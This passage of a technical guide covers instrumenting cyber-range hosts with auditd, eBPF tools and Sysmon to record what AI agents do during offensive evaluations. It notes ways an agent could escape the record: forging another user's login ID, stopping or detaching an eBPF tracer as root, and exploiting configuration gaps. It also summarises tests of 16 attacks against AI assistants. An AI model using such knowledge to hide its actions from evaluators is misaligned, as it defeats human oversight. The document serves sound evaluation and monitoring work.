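| PATH | `name= inode=7 rdev=88:04` | No file name, because the process used a handle; the device is terminal 4 |
| PROCTITLE | `autrace /bin/ls` | The process's command line |

John, working as root at a terminal, ran `autrace`, a tool that traces another program, and `autrace` checked what kind of file its output was going to. The `exe` field shows that the process was still `autrace` at this moment, although the command line could suggest it was `ls`. The command line is generally weaker evidence because a running program can overwrite its own command line. When a program starts, the kernel adds an EXECVE record with the arguments the new program received.

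A plain text search of the log can miss commands because the kernel writes an argument as hexadecimal digits when it contains a space, a quotation mark or an unusual character. *Detection and Response for Linux without EDR* (Bengen, 2024) shows a logged command in which `perl` and its option `-e` are legible, but the script that follows is a long block of digits. The script opens a remote shell, so it is the part the evaluator most needs to read. `ausearch -i` translates these fields.

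Software that processes the log has to assemble each event from its records. *auditd.conf(5)* warns that records from different events can be interleaved and that an event's records can arrive out of order. The time and serial number together identify an event on one host, but each host keeps its own count and restarts it after a reboot. Setting `name_format` to `hostname` adds the machine's name to every record, which shows where each record came from when several hosts send their logs to one place. Setting `log_format` to `enriched` adds user names when the records are written, which helps because user ID 1000 may belong to a different person on each machine.

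Gaps in the serial numbers can reveal some kinds of loss. If 5127 and 5129 are in the log and 5128 is missing, the kernel probably began event 5128, and someone later deleted its records or software lost them. An unbroken sequence does not prove that the log is complete. In Faith's code, the kernel checks for room in the queue before it assigns a number, so an event it drops entirely because the queue is full leaves no gap. The evaluator therefore needs to check the `lost` counter as well as the numbers.

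### The login user ID

The `auid` field in John's event is the login user ID. The login software sets it and `sudo` doesn't change it, so the record contains both `auid=john` and `uid=root`. If an agent steals John's SSH key, logs in with it and becomes root, the audit system still records its root commands with John's login ID.

A web server started at boot has an unset login ID. A shell that an attacker opens through the server inherits the unset ID and keeps it even after becoming root. In a range with simulated administrators, this helps distinguish the agent's root shell from the administrators' root shells, but not from system services, which also have unset login IDs.

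The unset value also makes a common filter unsafe on a target host. *audit.rules(7)* gives the conditions `auid>=1000` and `auid!=unset` for limiting records to real users. They remove a lot of noise from system services on an office server, but on a target host they would also remove every command that the agent runs through the exploited web server.

The login ID can also mislead because, according to the comments in Faith's code, a process whose login ID is unset needs no special rights to set it. An agent in the web server's shell could therefore give itself John's ID, and its later commands would appear to come from his session. The kernel writes a LOGIN record with the old and new values, and such a record from a process that descends from the web server should make the evaluator suspicious. The option `--loginuid-immutable` prevents changes only after the ID is first set, so it wouldn't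 stop the agent from doing this, and it can cause problems in some containers.

### Limits

The audit system has no field for containers. Edge (2016), in *Audit, namespaces, and containers*, reported on the difficulties that Red Hat developer Richard Guy Briggs had found in auditing them. Briggs (2021), in *audit*, submitted the eleventh version of a proposal to add a container identifier, but the list of rule fields in *auditctl(8)* still has none. auditd has to run on the host, where it records the host's process IDs instead of those visible inside the container. To match processes to containers, an evaluator can note the ID of each container's first process when it starts and trace later processes back to it. Giving each target its own virtual machine avoids the problem.

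A PATH record usually contains the file name as the program gave it, so `cat shadow` produces only `shadow`, and the evaluator has to add the directory from the CWD record. The resulting path can still be wrong, because `openat` can start from any directory that the process has already opened. The inode and device number are more reliable. An evaluator who records them for the credential and canary files before the run can identify those files whatever name the agent used.

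A file-open event doesn't prove that anyone used the file's contents. A canary string in the file shows that the contents reached the agent, with less overhead than logging every `read` and `write`. Bansal and colleagues logged these calls as part of a rule set of more than 40 system calls, on computers that run time-critical tasks such as drone control, and the volume was so high that the audit system lost events. Their system, Ellipsis, reduced the log by up to 93% by replacing expected sequences of calls with a single record, but it relies on programs that repeat the same short routines, which an attacked web server does not do. A `read` record also contains a handle number and a byte count but not the file's name or contents, so the evaluator has to find the earlier call that opened the handle to identify the file.

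Collectors on the same host also have to share the audit system. The kernel sends its main stream to one program and won't let another program replace a working auditd. Nyckowski advises turning auditd off before reading the stream with a different tool. That is no longer the only option, because the kernel can also broadcast a copy of each record to other listeners. However, it doesn't resend failed broadcasts or count them in `lost`, so an auditd plugin is a safer way to get a second copy. osquery, a tool for querying a machine's state, can also use the audit stream, so anyone who installs it alongside auditd should check which one is receiving the records.

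Tools also share one set of audit rules. A tool that deletes all rules when it starts also deletes those that other tools added. If the evaluator has already locked the configuration, a tool that starts later can't add its own rules.

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint used auditd to collect additional events on Linux, but dropped support for it in version 101.2408.0000, partly because of problems like these. It now uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. Microsoft says that auditd filled logs with noise, that its shared rules caused conflicts between applications, and that monitoring file events had high overhead. It also says that heavy network or file activity sometimes crashed the kernel under auditd. It expects eBPF to make systems more stable and to handle more events with less memory.

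Microsoft gives no measurements in its explanation, and it also lists known problems with eBPF, including kernel crashes or hangs on particular versions of Red Hat and Oracle Linux. Where a kernel doesn't support the eBPF sensor, Defender falls back to a simpler source that reports process events but misses file and socket events. Defender also has to work on customers' machines, alongside rules that Microsoft didn't write. An evaluator who builds the target hosts can prevent most rule conflicts by running a single audit consumer, but recording busy file activity still adds overhead.

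## Recording Linux hosts with eBPF programs

eBPF, the technology that replaced auditd in Microsoft's Defender, lets an administrator add small programs to a running Linux kernel. The name is short for extended Berkeley Packet Filter, after an older system that only inspected network packets. With auditd, an evaluator chooses among records that the kernel's developers designed. With eBPF, the evaluator decides what goes into each record, but also has to find the right place in the kernel to collect it.

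### From program to record

A developer usually writes an eBPF program in a restricted form of C and compiles it to bytecode, a set of simple instructions. A loader, an ordinary program running as root, passes the bytecode to the kernel. The kernel's verifier then checks the paths through the program and rejects it if it might never finish or might use memory it isn't allowed to access. Kernel modules, an older way to add code to the kernel, don't go through this check, and a mistake in one can crash the machine.

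The loader then attaches the program to a hook, a place in the kernel's code where it can call added programs. Each time a process reaches that place, the kernel runs the program and then continues. The program copies the details to be recorded into a ring buffer, a fixed-size area of memory that the kernel shares with user space. A reader, often the same program as the loader, takes the records out of the buffer and writes them to a file or sends them to another machine.

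When the buffer is full, the eBPF program's request for space fails immediately and the event is lost. Recording therefore can't freeze the target the way a full audit queue can, but nothing counts the lost events unless the program does. The short tracer for program starts in *BPF LSMs + Audit* (Lawler, 2026) has a 256-kilobyte buffer and returns without counting the event when it gets no space. In a range, the program should add one to a counter before returning, and the evaluator should read the counter after the run.

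### Four kinds of hook

A request to open a file passes through many kernel functions, and an eBPF program can run at several of them. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares the four main types of eBPF program for recording security events, each with its own kind of hook.

| Hook | Where the program runs | Stability across kernels | How it captures the outcome | Minimum kernel |
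|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Places that kernel developers marked in advance, including the start and end of system calls | High | A second program at the end of the call | 4.7 |
| Kprobe | The start or return of nearly any kernel function | Low | A second program on return | 4.1 |
| fentry/fexit | Nearly the same functions as a kprobe, with less work per event | Low | A program on return | 5.5 |
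| Linux Security Module (LSM) | Points where the kernel asks security modules for permission | High | The same program, but only for the permission decision | 5.7 |

Low stability means that a kernel update can rename or remove the function a program depends on. This is a serious problem for a company with thousands of different servers, but less so in a range, where the evaluator can fix each target's kernel version and test the tracer on it. A changed function can still go unnoticed after a routine update, so the loader should stop with an error if any program fails to attach.

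The LSM framework lets systems such as SELinux and AppArmor add permission checks to the kernel's ordinary ones. An eBPF program can attach to the framework's hooks if the kernel supports it and `/sys/kernel/security/lsm` includes `bpf`. If `bpf` is missing, the evaluator has to add it to the kernel's boot parameters. An attached program can refuse an operation by returning an error, so a program meant only for recording must never add a refusal of its own, because that would change the test.

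Arguments read at the start of a system call may differ from those the kernel acts on, whereas security-module hooks receive the kernel's own copy. However, several system calls can lead to the same permission check, so a record from these hooks shows that a process opened a file but not which call it used.

### Attempts and outcomes

Suppose the agent has a shell under the web server's account and runs `cat /etc/shadow`. An eBPF program attached to the start of the `openat` system call records the process and the path. The kernel then denies access because the account doesn't have permission to read the file. If the record doesn't include that result, a scoring script could count the failed attempt as a successful theft of the credential file.

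Agents make many requests that fail, and an evaluator who records only attempts will count these as successes. This can also distort comparisons between models, since an agent that tries every file on the server would appear to have achieved more than one that went straight to the right file. The evaluator can prevent this by also recording the result of each system call. One eBPF program runs at the start of the call and stores the arguments in a map, a table that eBPF programs share, under the ID of the calling thread. A second program runs at the end, looks up the arguments, adds the return value and writes one record. A negative return value normally means that the call failed.

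A security-module hook needs just one program, but it runs after the kernel checks ordinary file permissions. The failed `cat` above therefore never reaches the hook for opening files, and the hook doesn't record it. This is useful for listing successful opens, but it leaves out the failed ones that help to date a later privilege change. An evaluator who wants those must also record the end of the system call.

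The order of the security modules also matters, because the kernel stops calling them after the first refusal. If `bpf` is last in the list, the program runs only for operations that every other module has allowed. If it is first, the program also records operations that AppArmor later refuses. Tetragon's *Concepts*, part of the manual for an eBPF tool, gives a boot setting that puts `bpf` last, but its example of a working system has `bpf` first, so the actual order is worth checking on each target.

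An action that the kernel permits can still fail. For example, the kernel may allow a process to connect to another host, which then rejects the connection. To confirm that a connection succeeded, the evaluator needs a record that it was established or a matching record from the other machine.

### A minimal tracer

A tracer for process creation, privilege change and file access needs only five small programs. Three of them use the kernel's scheduler tracepoints `sched_process_fork`, `sched_process_exec` and `sched_process_exit`. The fork program links each child to its parent, and the exit program marks the point after which Linux may reuse the process's ID.

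The exec tracepoint fires after the kernel has loaded the new program, so an attempt to run a missing file produces no event. When it fires, the tracer can read the program's path and arguments, the process and parent IDs, and the start time. Getting the working directory takes more code because the tracer has to assemble its path from separate parts.

Lawler's tracer instead uses a security-module hook that runs before the new program replaces the old one. In a sample record from the same hook, the process starting `ls` is still named `bash`. His tracer gets the user ID from a standard eBPF function that returns the real ID. To recognise setuid programs, a tracer also needs the effective ID, which it can read from the kernel's data about the process.

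The fourth program records privilege changes at `commit_creds`, the kernel function that gives a process new user IDs and capabilities. An fentry program at this function can read both the old and new values, whereas an audit record of an identity call contains only the new ones. The kernel also calls `commit_creds` whenever a program starts, so the tracer should keep only the calls that change an ID or a capability.

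Tetragon's *Use Cases* shows how the choice of hook affects what is recorded. Hooks on the `setuid` family of system calls record two events when a user runs `su root`. These contain the requested ID of 0 but not whether the kernel granted it. When an ordinary user with ID 11 runs a setuid copy of `su`, a hook on `commit_creds` records the user's old ID, the new IDs of 0 and the full list of new capabilities. This hook covers every normal way to change a process's rights, but not an exploit that overwrites the IDs in kernel memory.

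The fifth program records file opens. Its core could look like this, without the headers, the definitions and the reader:

```c
SEC("lsm/file_open")
int BPF_PROG(record_open, struct file *file, int ret)
{
    struct task_struct *task = bpf_get_current_task_btf();
    struct file_key key = {};
    struct event *e;

    if (ret)                  /* another eBPF program refused */
        return ret;

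    /* Ignore files that are not on the evaluator's list */
    key.inode  = BPF_CORE_READ(file, f_inode, i_ino);
    key.device = BPF_CORE_READ(file, f_inode, i_sb, s_dev);
    if (!bpf_map_lookup_elem(&watched, &key))
        return 0;

    e = bpf_ringbuf_reserve(&events, sizeof(*e), 0);
    if (!e) {                 /* buffer full: count the loss */
        __sync_fetch_and_add(&lost, 1);
        return 0;
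    }
    e->time   = bpf_ktime_get_boot_ns();
    e->pid    = bpf_get_current_pid_tgid() >> 32;
    e->euid   = BPF_CORE_READ(task, cred, euid.val);
    e->cgroup = bpf_get_current_cgroup_id();
    e->inode  = key.inode;
    e->flags  = BPF_CORE_READ(file, f_flags);
    bpf_ringbuf_submit(e, 0);
    return 0;
}
```

Before the run, the loader puts the inode and device numbers of the credential file and the canary files into the `watched` map. The kernel encodes device numbers differently from the `stat` system call, so the loader has to convert them. The `flags` field shows whether the process asked to read or write. Because the filter runs inside the kernel, opens of other files never take up space in the buffer.

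The same hook covers opens by 64-bit programs, by 32-bit programs and through `io_uring`, while auditd needs separate rules for these. The evaluator can also record reads. When a process reads or writes an open file, the kernel checks permission again at a hook that Tetragon's file policy uses. When Tetragon's developers edited `/etc/passwd` with `vi`, that policy recorded three reads, a write and a change of the file's length. A filter for one canary file keeps the number of events small. A process can also map a file into its memory and then read it without further requests to the kernel, so the policy records the mapping.

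The reader should attach the programs before listing the processes that are already running. If it lists them first, it would miss any process that starts between the two steps. Timestamps in these events count from boot, so the reader also has to save what is needed to convert them to clock time.

### Following child processes and containers

On a busy host, an evaluator may want to record only one process and its descendants. The tracer can keep their IDs in a map. When a process in the map forks, the fork program adds the child's ID, and the exit program later removes it. The kernel runs the fork program before the child starts, so the child can't act before its ID is in the map. If the user-space reader updated the map instead, a short-lived child could finish its work before its ID was added.

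In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested 16 attacks against four AI assistants, including OpenClaw. To judge reliably whether each attack had worked, they wrote an eBPF monitor that watched for a target event, such as a write to a protected file, as it happened. The assistant's reply was not enough evidence, and checking the machine afterwards could miss effects that the assistant had since undone.

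Pirch and colleagues attached their monitor to the assistant's main process, so it could miss the work of child processes. It could also miss commands run in Docker containers. To run one, the assistant sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background service, and the new process descends from that service instead of from the assistant. They added filters for the system calls that create processes and for all Docker commands on the machine, and report that this covered every combination of agents, sub-agents and containers in their tests.

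For each test, they restored a virtual machine to a clean snapshot, started the assistant and attached the monitor. The test ended in success when the target event appeared, or in failure when the time limit passed. A failure result is therefore correct only if the monitor didn't miss the event. All 16 attacks worked against OpenClaw within three attempts, and these results are more reliable because the monitor recorded the target event for each attack.

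The choice of target event matters as much as the choice of monitor. One attack aimed to make the assistant IronClaw, running on GPT-5.5, reveal another user's secret. IronClaw read the secret but returned it only in redacted form, so Pirch and colleagues counted the attack as a failure. A test that checked only whether IronClaw read the secret would have counted the attack as a leak.

A list of descendants works well on the attack machine, where the evaluator knows which process runs the agent's commands. On a target, the evaluator doesn't know in advance which process the agent will take over. A list that starts from the web server would miss commands that the agent plants for a scheduler running as root. It is safer to record process creation for the whole target and work out the lineage afterwards.

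The tracer can use cgroups, which are groups of processes that the kernel manages together, to link events to containers. Docker and similar software give each container its own cgroup, so a cgroup ID in the event can identify the container even when the process lineage leads back to the Docker daemon. The reader should save each container's name and cgroup ID when the container starts, because the container may be gone by the end of the run.

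Process IDs need care too, because a process in a container has one ID on the host and another inside the container. Ortiz's *eBPF for security*, an older post from the security company Red Canary, explains that the audit record of a fork contains the child's container ID for the process, while later records of the same child use its host ID. This mismatch breaks the recorded link between parent and child. An eBPF program can read the host ID from kernel data in both cases.

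Since version 6.0, the kernel has also been able to limit a security-module program to processes in a chosen cgroup. Houssel and colleagues found that this adds less overhead than checking the cgroup inside the program. But if the agent escapes from the container and gets the host to run a command, that command may belong to a different cgroup and leave no record. A test that includes container escapes should record the whole host and keep the cgroup ID in each event.

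### Tetragon, Tracee and Falco

Most evaluators don't need to write their own tracer, because several open-source tools already attach eBPF programs, follow processes and add container names. Tetragon is part of the Cilium networking project, and Tracee comes from Aqua Security. Falco applies detection rules to the same kind of system-call stream that the related tool Sysdig captures for later analysis.

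| | Tetragon | Tracee | Falco and Sysdig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy language | YAML files that name kernel hooks, arguments and filters | YAML files that name ready-made events, with a scope and filters | Conditions on event fields, such as the program's path |
| Container awareness | Container and Kubernetes details in each event; can filter in the kernel | Host and container process IDs, cgroup and container; can filter in the kernel | Container details; Sysdig filters by container after capture |
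| Events without extra policies | Program starts and exits | A built-in catalogue, with more than 400 system calls to choose from | Falco: alerts from its rules. Sysdig: a broad stream of system calls |
| Output | JSON file or a network interface called gRPC | JSON, one object per line | Falco: alerts as text or JSON. Sysdig: capture files |

Tetragon is the closest match for the three event kinds. It records program starts and exits by default, and its example policies cover privilege changes and file access. Each process gets a unique `exec_id`, and its events also include the parent's, so the lineage survives when Linux reuses a process ID. Tetragon was built with Kubernetes in mind, a system for running containers on many machines, but it can also load policies from a local file at startup. The following policy records opens of the credential file and the canary from the auditd example:

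```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1
kind: TracingPolicy
metadata:
  name: "credential-and-canary"
spec:
  lsmhooks:
  - hook: "file_open"
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "file"
    selectors:
    - matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Equal"
        values:
        - "/etc/shadow"
        - "/srv/backup/staff.csv"
```

The example policy in Tetragon's manual has an extra condition that limits it to `/usr/bin/cat`, so on a target host it would miss the implant in CAM-LDS that opened `/etc/shadow` by itself. Some of the manual's other examples kill the process that triggers them, so an evaluator who copies one should remove that action first.

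According to Tetragon's manual, its file policy, which matches by path, produces no event if a program reaches the file through a hard link (a second name for the same inode) or a different mount. An auditd file rule and the tracer above both record access through a hard link.

Tracee is easier to start with for someone who doesn't know the names of kernel functions. According to Aqua Security, it treats everything from a single system call to a detection as an event, and one policy can combine them. This makes the output less uniform. DefectDojo's *Tracee*, a guide to importing the data into another tool, explains that raw events, detections and Tracee's own log messages arrive in the same stream. A scoring script has to separate them, because a detection is Tracee's interpretation of an event and shouldn't count as a second event.

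Falco's rules are the most convenient for describing suspicious behaviour. Douglas (2024) describes a new feature that lets a rule compare two fields to detect a process that deletes its own program file. But Falco raises an alert only when a rule matches, and alerts covered a small part of the attack steps in CAM-LDS. The evaluator therefore needs the underlying events for ground truth. Sysdig announced that Falco 0.42 can record these events for later replay, and the Sysdig tool can capture the event stream directly.

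Falco also shows why an evaluator should keep the same version of a tool throughout a series of runs. To improve performance, its developers removed the separate events for the start of most system calls. The remaining events, from the end of the call, include the result, which is useful to an evaluator. But according to Falco's notes for version 0.43, the change accidentally removed the path that a process had passed to `execve`. If that path was a symbolic link, the record no longer contained the name the agent had used. A scoring script that relied on this field would have failed until version 0.43 restored it.

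### The proposal to write eBPF events to the audit log

Each of these tools keeps its own log, so an evaluator who also runs auditd has to match the two logs by process ID and time. A security program written in eBPF also has no standard place to report what it did. If such a program stops a process from creating an isolated user environment, the audit log may show that the system call failed, but it doesn't identify the program that blocked it.

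In March 2026, Lawler, an engineer at Cloudflare, proposed kernel functions that would let eBPF security programs write audit records. Each record would contain the eBPF program's ID and the process name. In his demonstration, the new record for an `ls` command has the same timestamp and serial number as the kernel's records for that command, so a search returns them together. The program ID is a weak identifier because the kernel can later reuse it for another program. Lawler suggests that a tag tied to the program's code might be better.

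Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF in the kernel, rejected the idea, calling the audit system an inefficient way to pass messages. He added that eBPF programs can already use ring buffers, which user-space tools could be adapted to read. Lawler replied that audit keeps all messages about one system call together and reduces the need for custom logging, but Starovoitov did not accept this. Paul Moore, who maintains the audit system, objected that Starovoitov's response gave no technical review of the patches. In April, Moore wrote that, despite such rejections, he might have to consider sending patches to Linus Torvalds, who has the final say over the kernel.

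Lawler presented the proposal at the Linux Security Summit in May 2026 and said its performance still needed work. An evaluator who builds a range now should plan for two separate logs. Starovoitov's answer works for a single host, since the evaluator controls the reader and can give it any format. Lawler's point about scattered context is stronger for an outside reviewer, who would have to understand and trust a custom reader before using its records.

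### Choosing between eBPF and auditd

eBPF is the better choice when the targets run containers, when the evaluator needs IDs from before and after a privilege change, or when reads of a canary file matter. It also fills the gap that auditd left in the last step of the example path. Tetragon's policy for network connections records the local address and port as well as the destination. Several eBPF tools can run side by side without taking records from each other, so adding one for this purpose doesn't disturb auditd.

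If a target has no containers and the evaluator wants to record only program starts, identity changes and activity on a few files, auditd is usually enough. It needs no custom code and comes with a record format and a loss counter. It records the login user ID in each event, and the evaluator can lock its rules until the next reboot. An eBPF tracer has no equivalent lock by default, so an agent with root can stop the process that reads its events or detach its eBPF programs.

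The target's kernel may determine which recording method the evaluator can use. Some scenarios depend on a flaw in an old kernel, and kernels older than 5.7 normally can't attach eBPF programs to security-module hooks. Upgrading the kernel would add this support but remove the flaw the scenario needs. The evaluator can instead use tracepoints and kprobes if the kernel supports them, or auditd if it doesn't.

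eBPF does not guarantee a complete record either. Houssel and colleagues found considerable event loss in tools that capture a broad range of system calls. A tracer with five eBPF programs and in-kernel filters writes much less to its buffer, but the evaluator still has to test it under the load of a real run.

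## Recording Windows hosts with Sysmon, and querying hosts with osquery

Ranges built around Active Directory consist largely of Windows machines, which can't run auditd or the Linux eBPF tools. The usual collector on these machines is Sysmon (System Monitor), a free Microsoft tool that writes detailed events to the Windows event log. Sysmon records process creation well but doesn't record file reads or logons, so the evaluator also needs the Windows security log. osquery runs on both Windows and Linux. It is more useful for listing what is on a machine at a given moment, though it can also store events.

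### How Sysmon works

Sysmon consists of a driver, which observes activity from inside the Windows kernel, and a service, which writes the events to the log `Microsoft-Windows-Sysmon/Operational` with times in UTC. Windows loads the driver early in the boot process, and once the service starts, it logs what the driver has already observed (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024, *Sysmon v15.15*).

Sysmon doesn't judge whether an event is suspicious, and it doesn't hide. An agent that lists the running services can find it, although the `DriverName` setting gives the driver and service a less obvious name. These are the events that matter most in a range:

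| Event | What it records | Use in a range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process creation, with the command lines of the process and its parent | Lineage, user and integrity level |
| 3 | Network connection, with addresses, ports and process | Movement between hosts |
| 5 | Process end | How long a process lived |
| 9 | Raw read from a disk or volume | File theft that bypasses file auditing |
| 10 | One process opening another | Password theft from memory |
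| 11 | File creation or overwriting | Tools and scripts the agent brings in |
| 23, 26 | File deletion, with or without a saved copy | Clean-up after an attack |
| 4, 16 | Sysmon starting, stopping or changing its configuration | Gaps and changes in the record |
| 255 | An error inside Sysmon, for example under heavy load | A warning that events may be missing |

Event 23 is useful when an agent deletes its own script, because Sysmon keeps a copy in a protected directory. That directory can grow very large, so it is best to save copies of only a few file types and use event 26, which logs deletions without saving the file, for the rest.

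### A configuration for a target host

An XML file determines what Sysmon records. Each event type has its own tag. With `onmatch="include"`, Sysmon records only events that match the rules inside the tag. With `onmatch="exclude"`, it records all events of that type except those that match. Sysmon therefore records every event of a type if its exclude list is empty, as Microsoft's *Enable and configure Sysmon in Windows* points out, and none if its include list is empty. If an event matches both kinds of rule, Sysmon drops it.

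The following file extends Microsoft's minimal example for use on a target:

```xml
<Sysmon schemaversion="4.90">
  <HashAlgorithms>SHA256</HashAlgorithms>
  <DnsLookup>False</DnsLookup>
  <EventFiltering>
    <!-- Empty exclude lists: record every event of these types -->
    <ProcessCreate onmatch="exclude" />
    <ProcessTerminate onmatch="exclude" />
    <NetworkConnect onmatch="exclude" />
    <RawAccessRead onmatch="exclude" />
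    <FileCreate onmatch="exclude" />
    <FileDeleteDetected onmatch="exclude" />

    <!-- Record process access only for the process that holds credentials -->
    <ProcessAccess onmatch="include">
      <TargetImage condition="image">lsass.exe</TargetImage>
    </ProcessAccess>
  </EventFiltering>
</Sysmon>
```

The command `sysmon -i` followed by the file's path installs Sysmon with this configuration, and `sysmon -c` replaces the configuration later. Neither command requires a restart. Network events are off by default, so a default installation would not record the agent's connections to other hosts. Turning off `DnsLookup` stops Sysmon from adding traffic to the range by looking up a name for each address.

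Process access logging needs a filter because diagnostic programs constantly open other processes. The process to monitor is `lsass.exe`, because it checks Windows logins and holds password hashes in memory.

Microsoft also links to ready-made configurations, such as SwiftOnSecurity's `sysmon-config`. These are useful for learning the format, but they exclude common activity to keep logs manageable in ordinary use. On a target host, each exclusion can leave some of the agent's activity unrecorded.

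Older configuration files can also filter events in unintended ways, because Sysmon's default for combining rules depends on the schema version at the top of the file. Up to version 4.1, rules on different fields combine with OR by default, and above it with AND. If an evaluator wants to exclude a backup program only when it runs under the backup account, Sysmon would, under an old schema version, drop every event from that program and every event from that account. Setting `groupRelation` in a rule group makes the choice explicit.

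Two Sysmon event types don't belong in a range because either could stop an attack that would otherwise have worked. Event 27 blocks the creation of executable files, and event 28 blocks tools that securely erase files. Event 29 records new executable files without blocking them.

### How the agent got the hash

An evaluator could use these events to narrow down how an agent obtained an administrator's NT hash, which can't be determined from the hash alone. If the agent read the hash from memory, event 10 should show a process opening `lsass.exe`. Security software also opens `lsass.exe`, so the evaluator has to trace the process back to the agent.

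If the agent copied the account database from a domain controller, the evidence depends on the method. Windows keeps that file locked, but the agent could have read the raw disk, which produces Sysmon event 9, or run a backup tool, which leaves a process creation event and probably a file creation event for the copy.

An agent can pose as a second domain controller without running a program on the real one, so Sysmon there would show a connection at most. To record more, the evaluator would have to turn on directory access auditing in the security log. If the agent used its Kali machine to calculate the hash from a password, the Windows hosts would not record that step.

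### Process GUIDs and logon IDs

Windows reuses process IDs, as Linux does, so Sysmon gives each process a GUID, an identifier that is unique across all the machines in a domain. A process creation event contains the GUIDs of both the process and its parent, so the evaluator can trace which process started which even when two processes have had the same ID.

Sysmon generates this GUID itself, so it doesn't appear in the security log. The evaluator can match records between the two logs by process ID and time, or by logon ID.

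Windows assigns a logon ID to each login session. Sysmon includes it in process creation events, and event 4624 in the security log includes it when the session begins. According to Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*, Windows writes this event on the machine that someone logged on to, not the one they came from. The event can also contain the source address and port, as the field list in EventSentry's *Event ID 4624* shows. With invented values, a move from one Windows host to another could look like this:

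| Host | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| APP01 | Sysmon event 1 | `tool.exe` starts, process GUID A |
| APP01 | Sysmon event 3 | Process A connects to FILE01 from port 50122 |
| FILE01 | Security event 4624 | `svc_backup` logs on from APP01, port 50122, logon ID 0x5A31C |
| FILE01 | Sysmon event 1 | `cmd.exe` starts, logon ID 0x5A31C |

The port links the first host to the logon, and the logon ID links the logon to the shell. These links would confirm the last step of the four-step path, but real records are often less complete. Some logon events have empty source fields. Connections made with Windows' own file-sharing client appear under the System process instead of the program that requested them. If the agent starts its commands through a Windows service, they usually run as SYSTEM, the operating system's own account, whose logon ID is always 0x3E7. The evaluator then has to trace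 the shell back to the service and find out who created the service.

An administrator can also have two sessions at once, one with ordinary rights and one with full rights. Event 4624 links them through its Linked Logon ID field, and its Elevated Token field shows which one has full rights. Logon IDs are unique only on one machine and only until it restarts, so a scoring script should store them with the host name and boot time. Sysmon also provides a session GUID, which is unique across machines and restarts.

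### What Sysmon leaves out

Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* describes no event for an ordinary file read, a file rename or a logon. An agent could therefore open a canary file with a program that was already running, and Sysmon would record nothing. Event 11 covers files that a process creates or overwrites, so a small edit inside an existing file may not produce an event either.

Sysmon has no event for a privilege change. If a process takes over a SYSTEM token and then starts a shell, the evaluator can see that an ordinary user's process has a child running as SYSTEM. But if the process never starts another program, Sysmon doesn't reveal the change.

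Perez, in *Building a Detection Foundation*, describes Sysmon as a complement to native Windows logging, and in a range the two are hard to separate. The security log can record file access, but object-access auditing is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Audit object access*. The evaluator has to turn on the File System audit category and then add an audit entry to each chosen file. These entries form the file's system access control list, or SACL. The following PowerShell commands do both for an invented canary file and also turn on logon events:

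```powershell
auditpol /set /subcategory:"File System" /success:enable /failure:enable
auditpol /set /subcategory:"Logon" /success:enable /failure:enable

$path = "C:\Backup\staff.csv"
$acl  = Get-Acl -Path $path -Audit
$rule = New-Object System.Security.AccessControl.FileSystemAuditRule(
          "Everyone", "ReadData,WriteData,Delete", "Success,Failure")
$acl.AddAuditRule($rule)
Set-Acl -Path $path -AclObject $acl
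```

One of the resulting events, 4656, shows that a process asked for access and whether Windows granted it, but Microsoft notes that it doesn't show that the operation took place. Another, 4663, shows that the process used the access right, according to Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object*. Event 4663 has no failure version, so refused attempts appear only as 4656. For a canary file, 4663 is stronger evidence than a Linux audit record of an open, but it doesn't replace a canary string.

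Microsoft's *Audit File System* also lists event 4660 for deleting a file and 4664 for creating a hard link to it. It warns that unnecessary SACLs fill the log with useless records, so auditing a handful of files is better than auditing a whole drive. Before the first run, the evaluator should open the canary once with an account that has permission and once with one that doesn't, and check that both attempts appear in the log.

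The security log has its own process creation event, 4688. Hermes Codex's *Artifact Analysis* explains that analysts can connect it to event 4624 through the logon ID. Event 4688 is worth enabling as a second record of program starts in case Sysmon fails.

### Built-in Sysmon and the Linux version

For more than a decade, Sysmon was a separate download without official support for production use. According to TurboGeek's *Windows 11 Now Has Built-In Sysmon*, an update in March 2026 added it to Windows 11 as an optional feature, with the same event schema and configuration format. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* also lists it for Windows Server 2025. Sysmon stays off until an administrator enables the feature and installs the service.

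The separate Sysmon download is still available and runs on Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016 or later. NXLog lists Sysmon 15.21, from June 2026, as the latest version. Microsoft doesn't support running the built-in and standalone versions on the same machine, so anyone who wants the built-in version has to uninstall the standalone one first.

For a range, the main difference is how updates arrive. Windows Update replaces the built-in version's files even when Sysmon is off, so two runs a month apart could use different versions. The evaluator can avoid this by freezing the machine image for the whole series of runs. The built-in version also translates its event messages into the system's language, but the XML data stays the same, so a scoring script should read the XML and ignore the message text.

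Sysmon for Linux is a separate open-source program that uses eBPF and writes events to the system log in Sysmon's format. It supports only some of Sysmon's event types. It suits a team that already has software for reading Sysmon events. Otherwise, auditd or Tetragon gives more control over the events that matter on Linux.

### Using Windows and Linux records together

Chen and colleagues used both Sysmon and Linux Audit in the replay system for CyberClear, which they published in September 2026. The system replays suspected attack steps from virtual machine snapshots, so each replay starts from the same state. Sysmon records process creation, network connections and file activity. Linux Audit records chosen system calls and file operations, and the network monitor Zeek records the traffic. The system then compares these records with the original evidence and revises the steps that don't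 fit.

To find out how much this helped, the team removed the validation stage and retested the system with GPT-5.6-Terra. Its average score for reconstructing attacks fell from 0.72 to 0.65 on a 0-to-1 scale. That was the largest drop from removing any one of three components, though removing the system's memory for evidence lowered the score almost as much. Because the team removed the whole stage at once, the test doesn't show how much Sysmon and Linux Audit each contributed. Another language model did the scoring, although its scores agreed closely with those of two human experts.

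One of their examples shows why parent processes matter. In the original attack, Python started a Bash shell, which ran `stty`, a terminal tool, and `chmod`, which changes file permissions. A competing system, AgentVerse, reported that Python had started `stty` directly, although the audit log showed Bash as its parent. It also reported that `stty` led to `chmod`, when Bash had started each separately. Both mistakes are easy to make from a list of commands in time order, but parent IDs show which process started each command.

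A replay can show only that a step works on a similar machine. The evaluator still needs the records from the original hosts to show that the agent took that step during the run.

### osquery's two kinds of table

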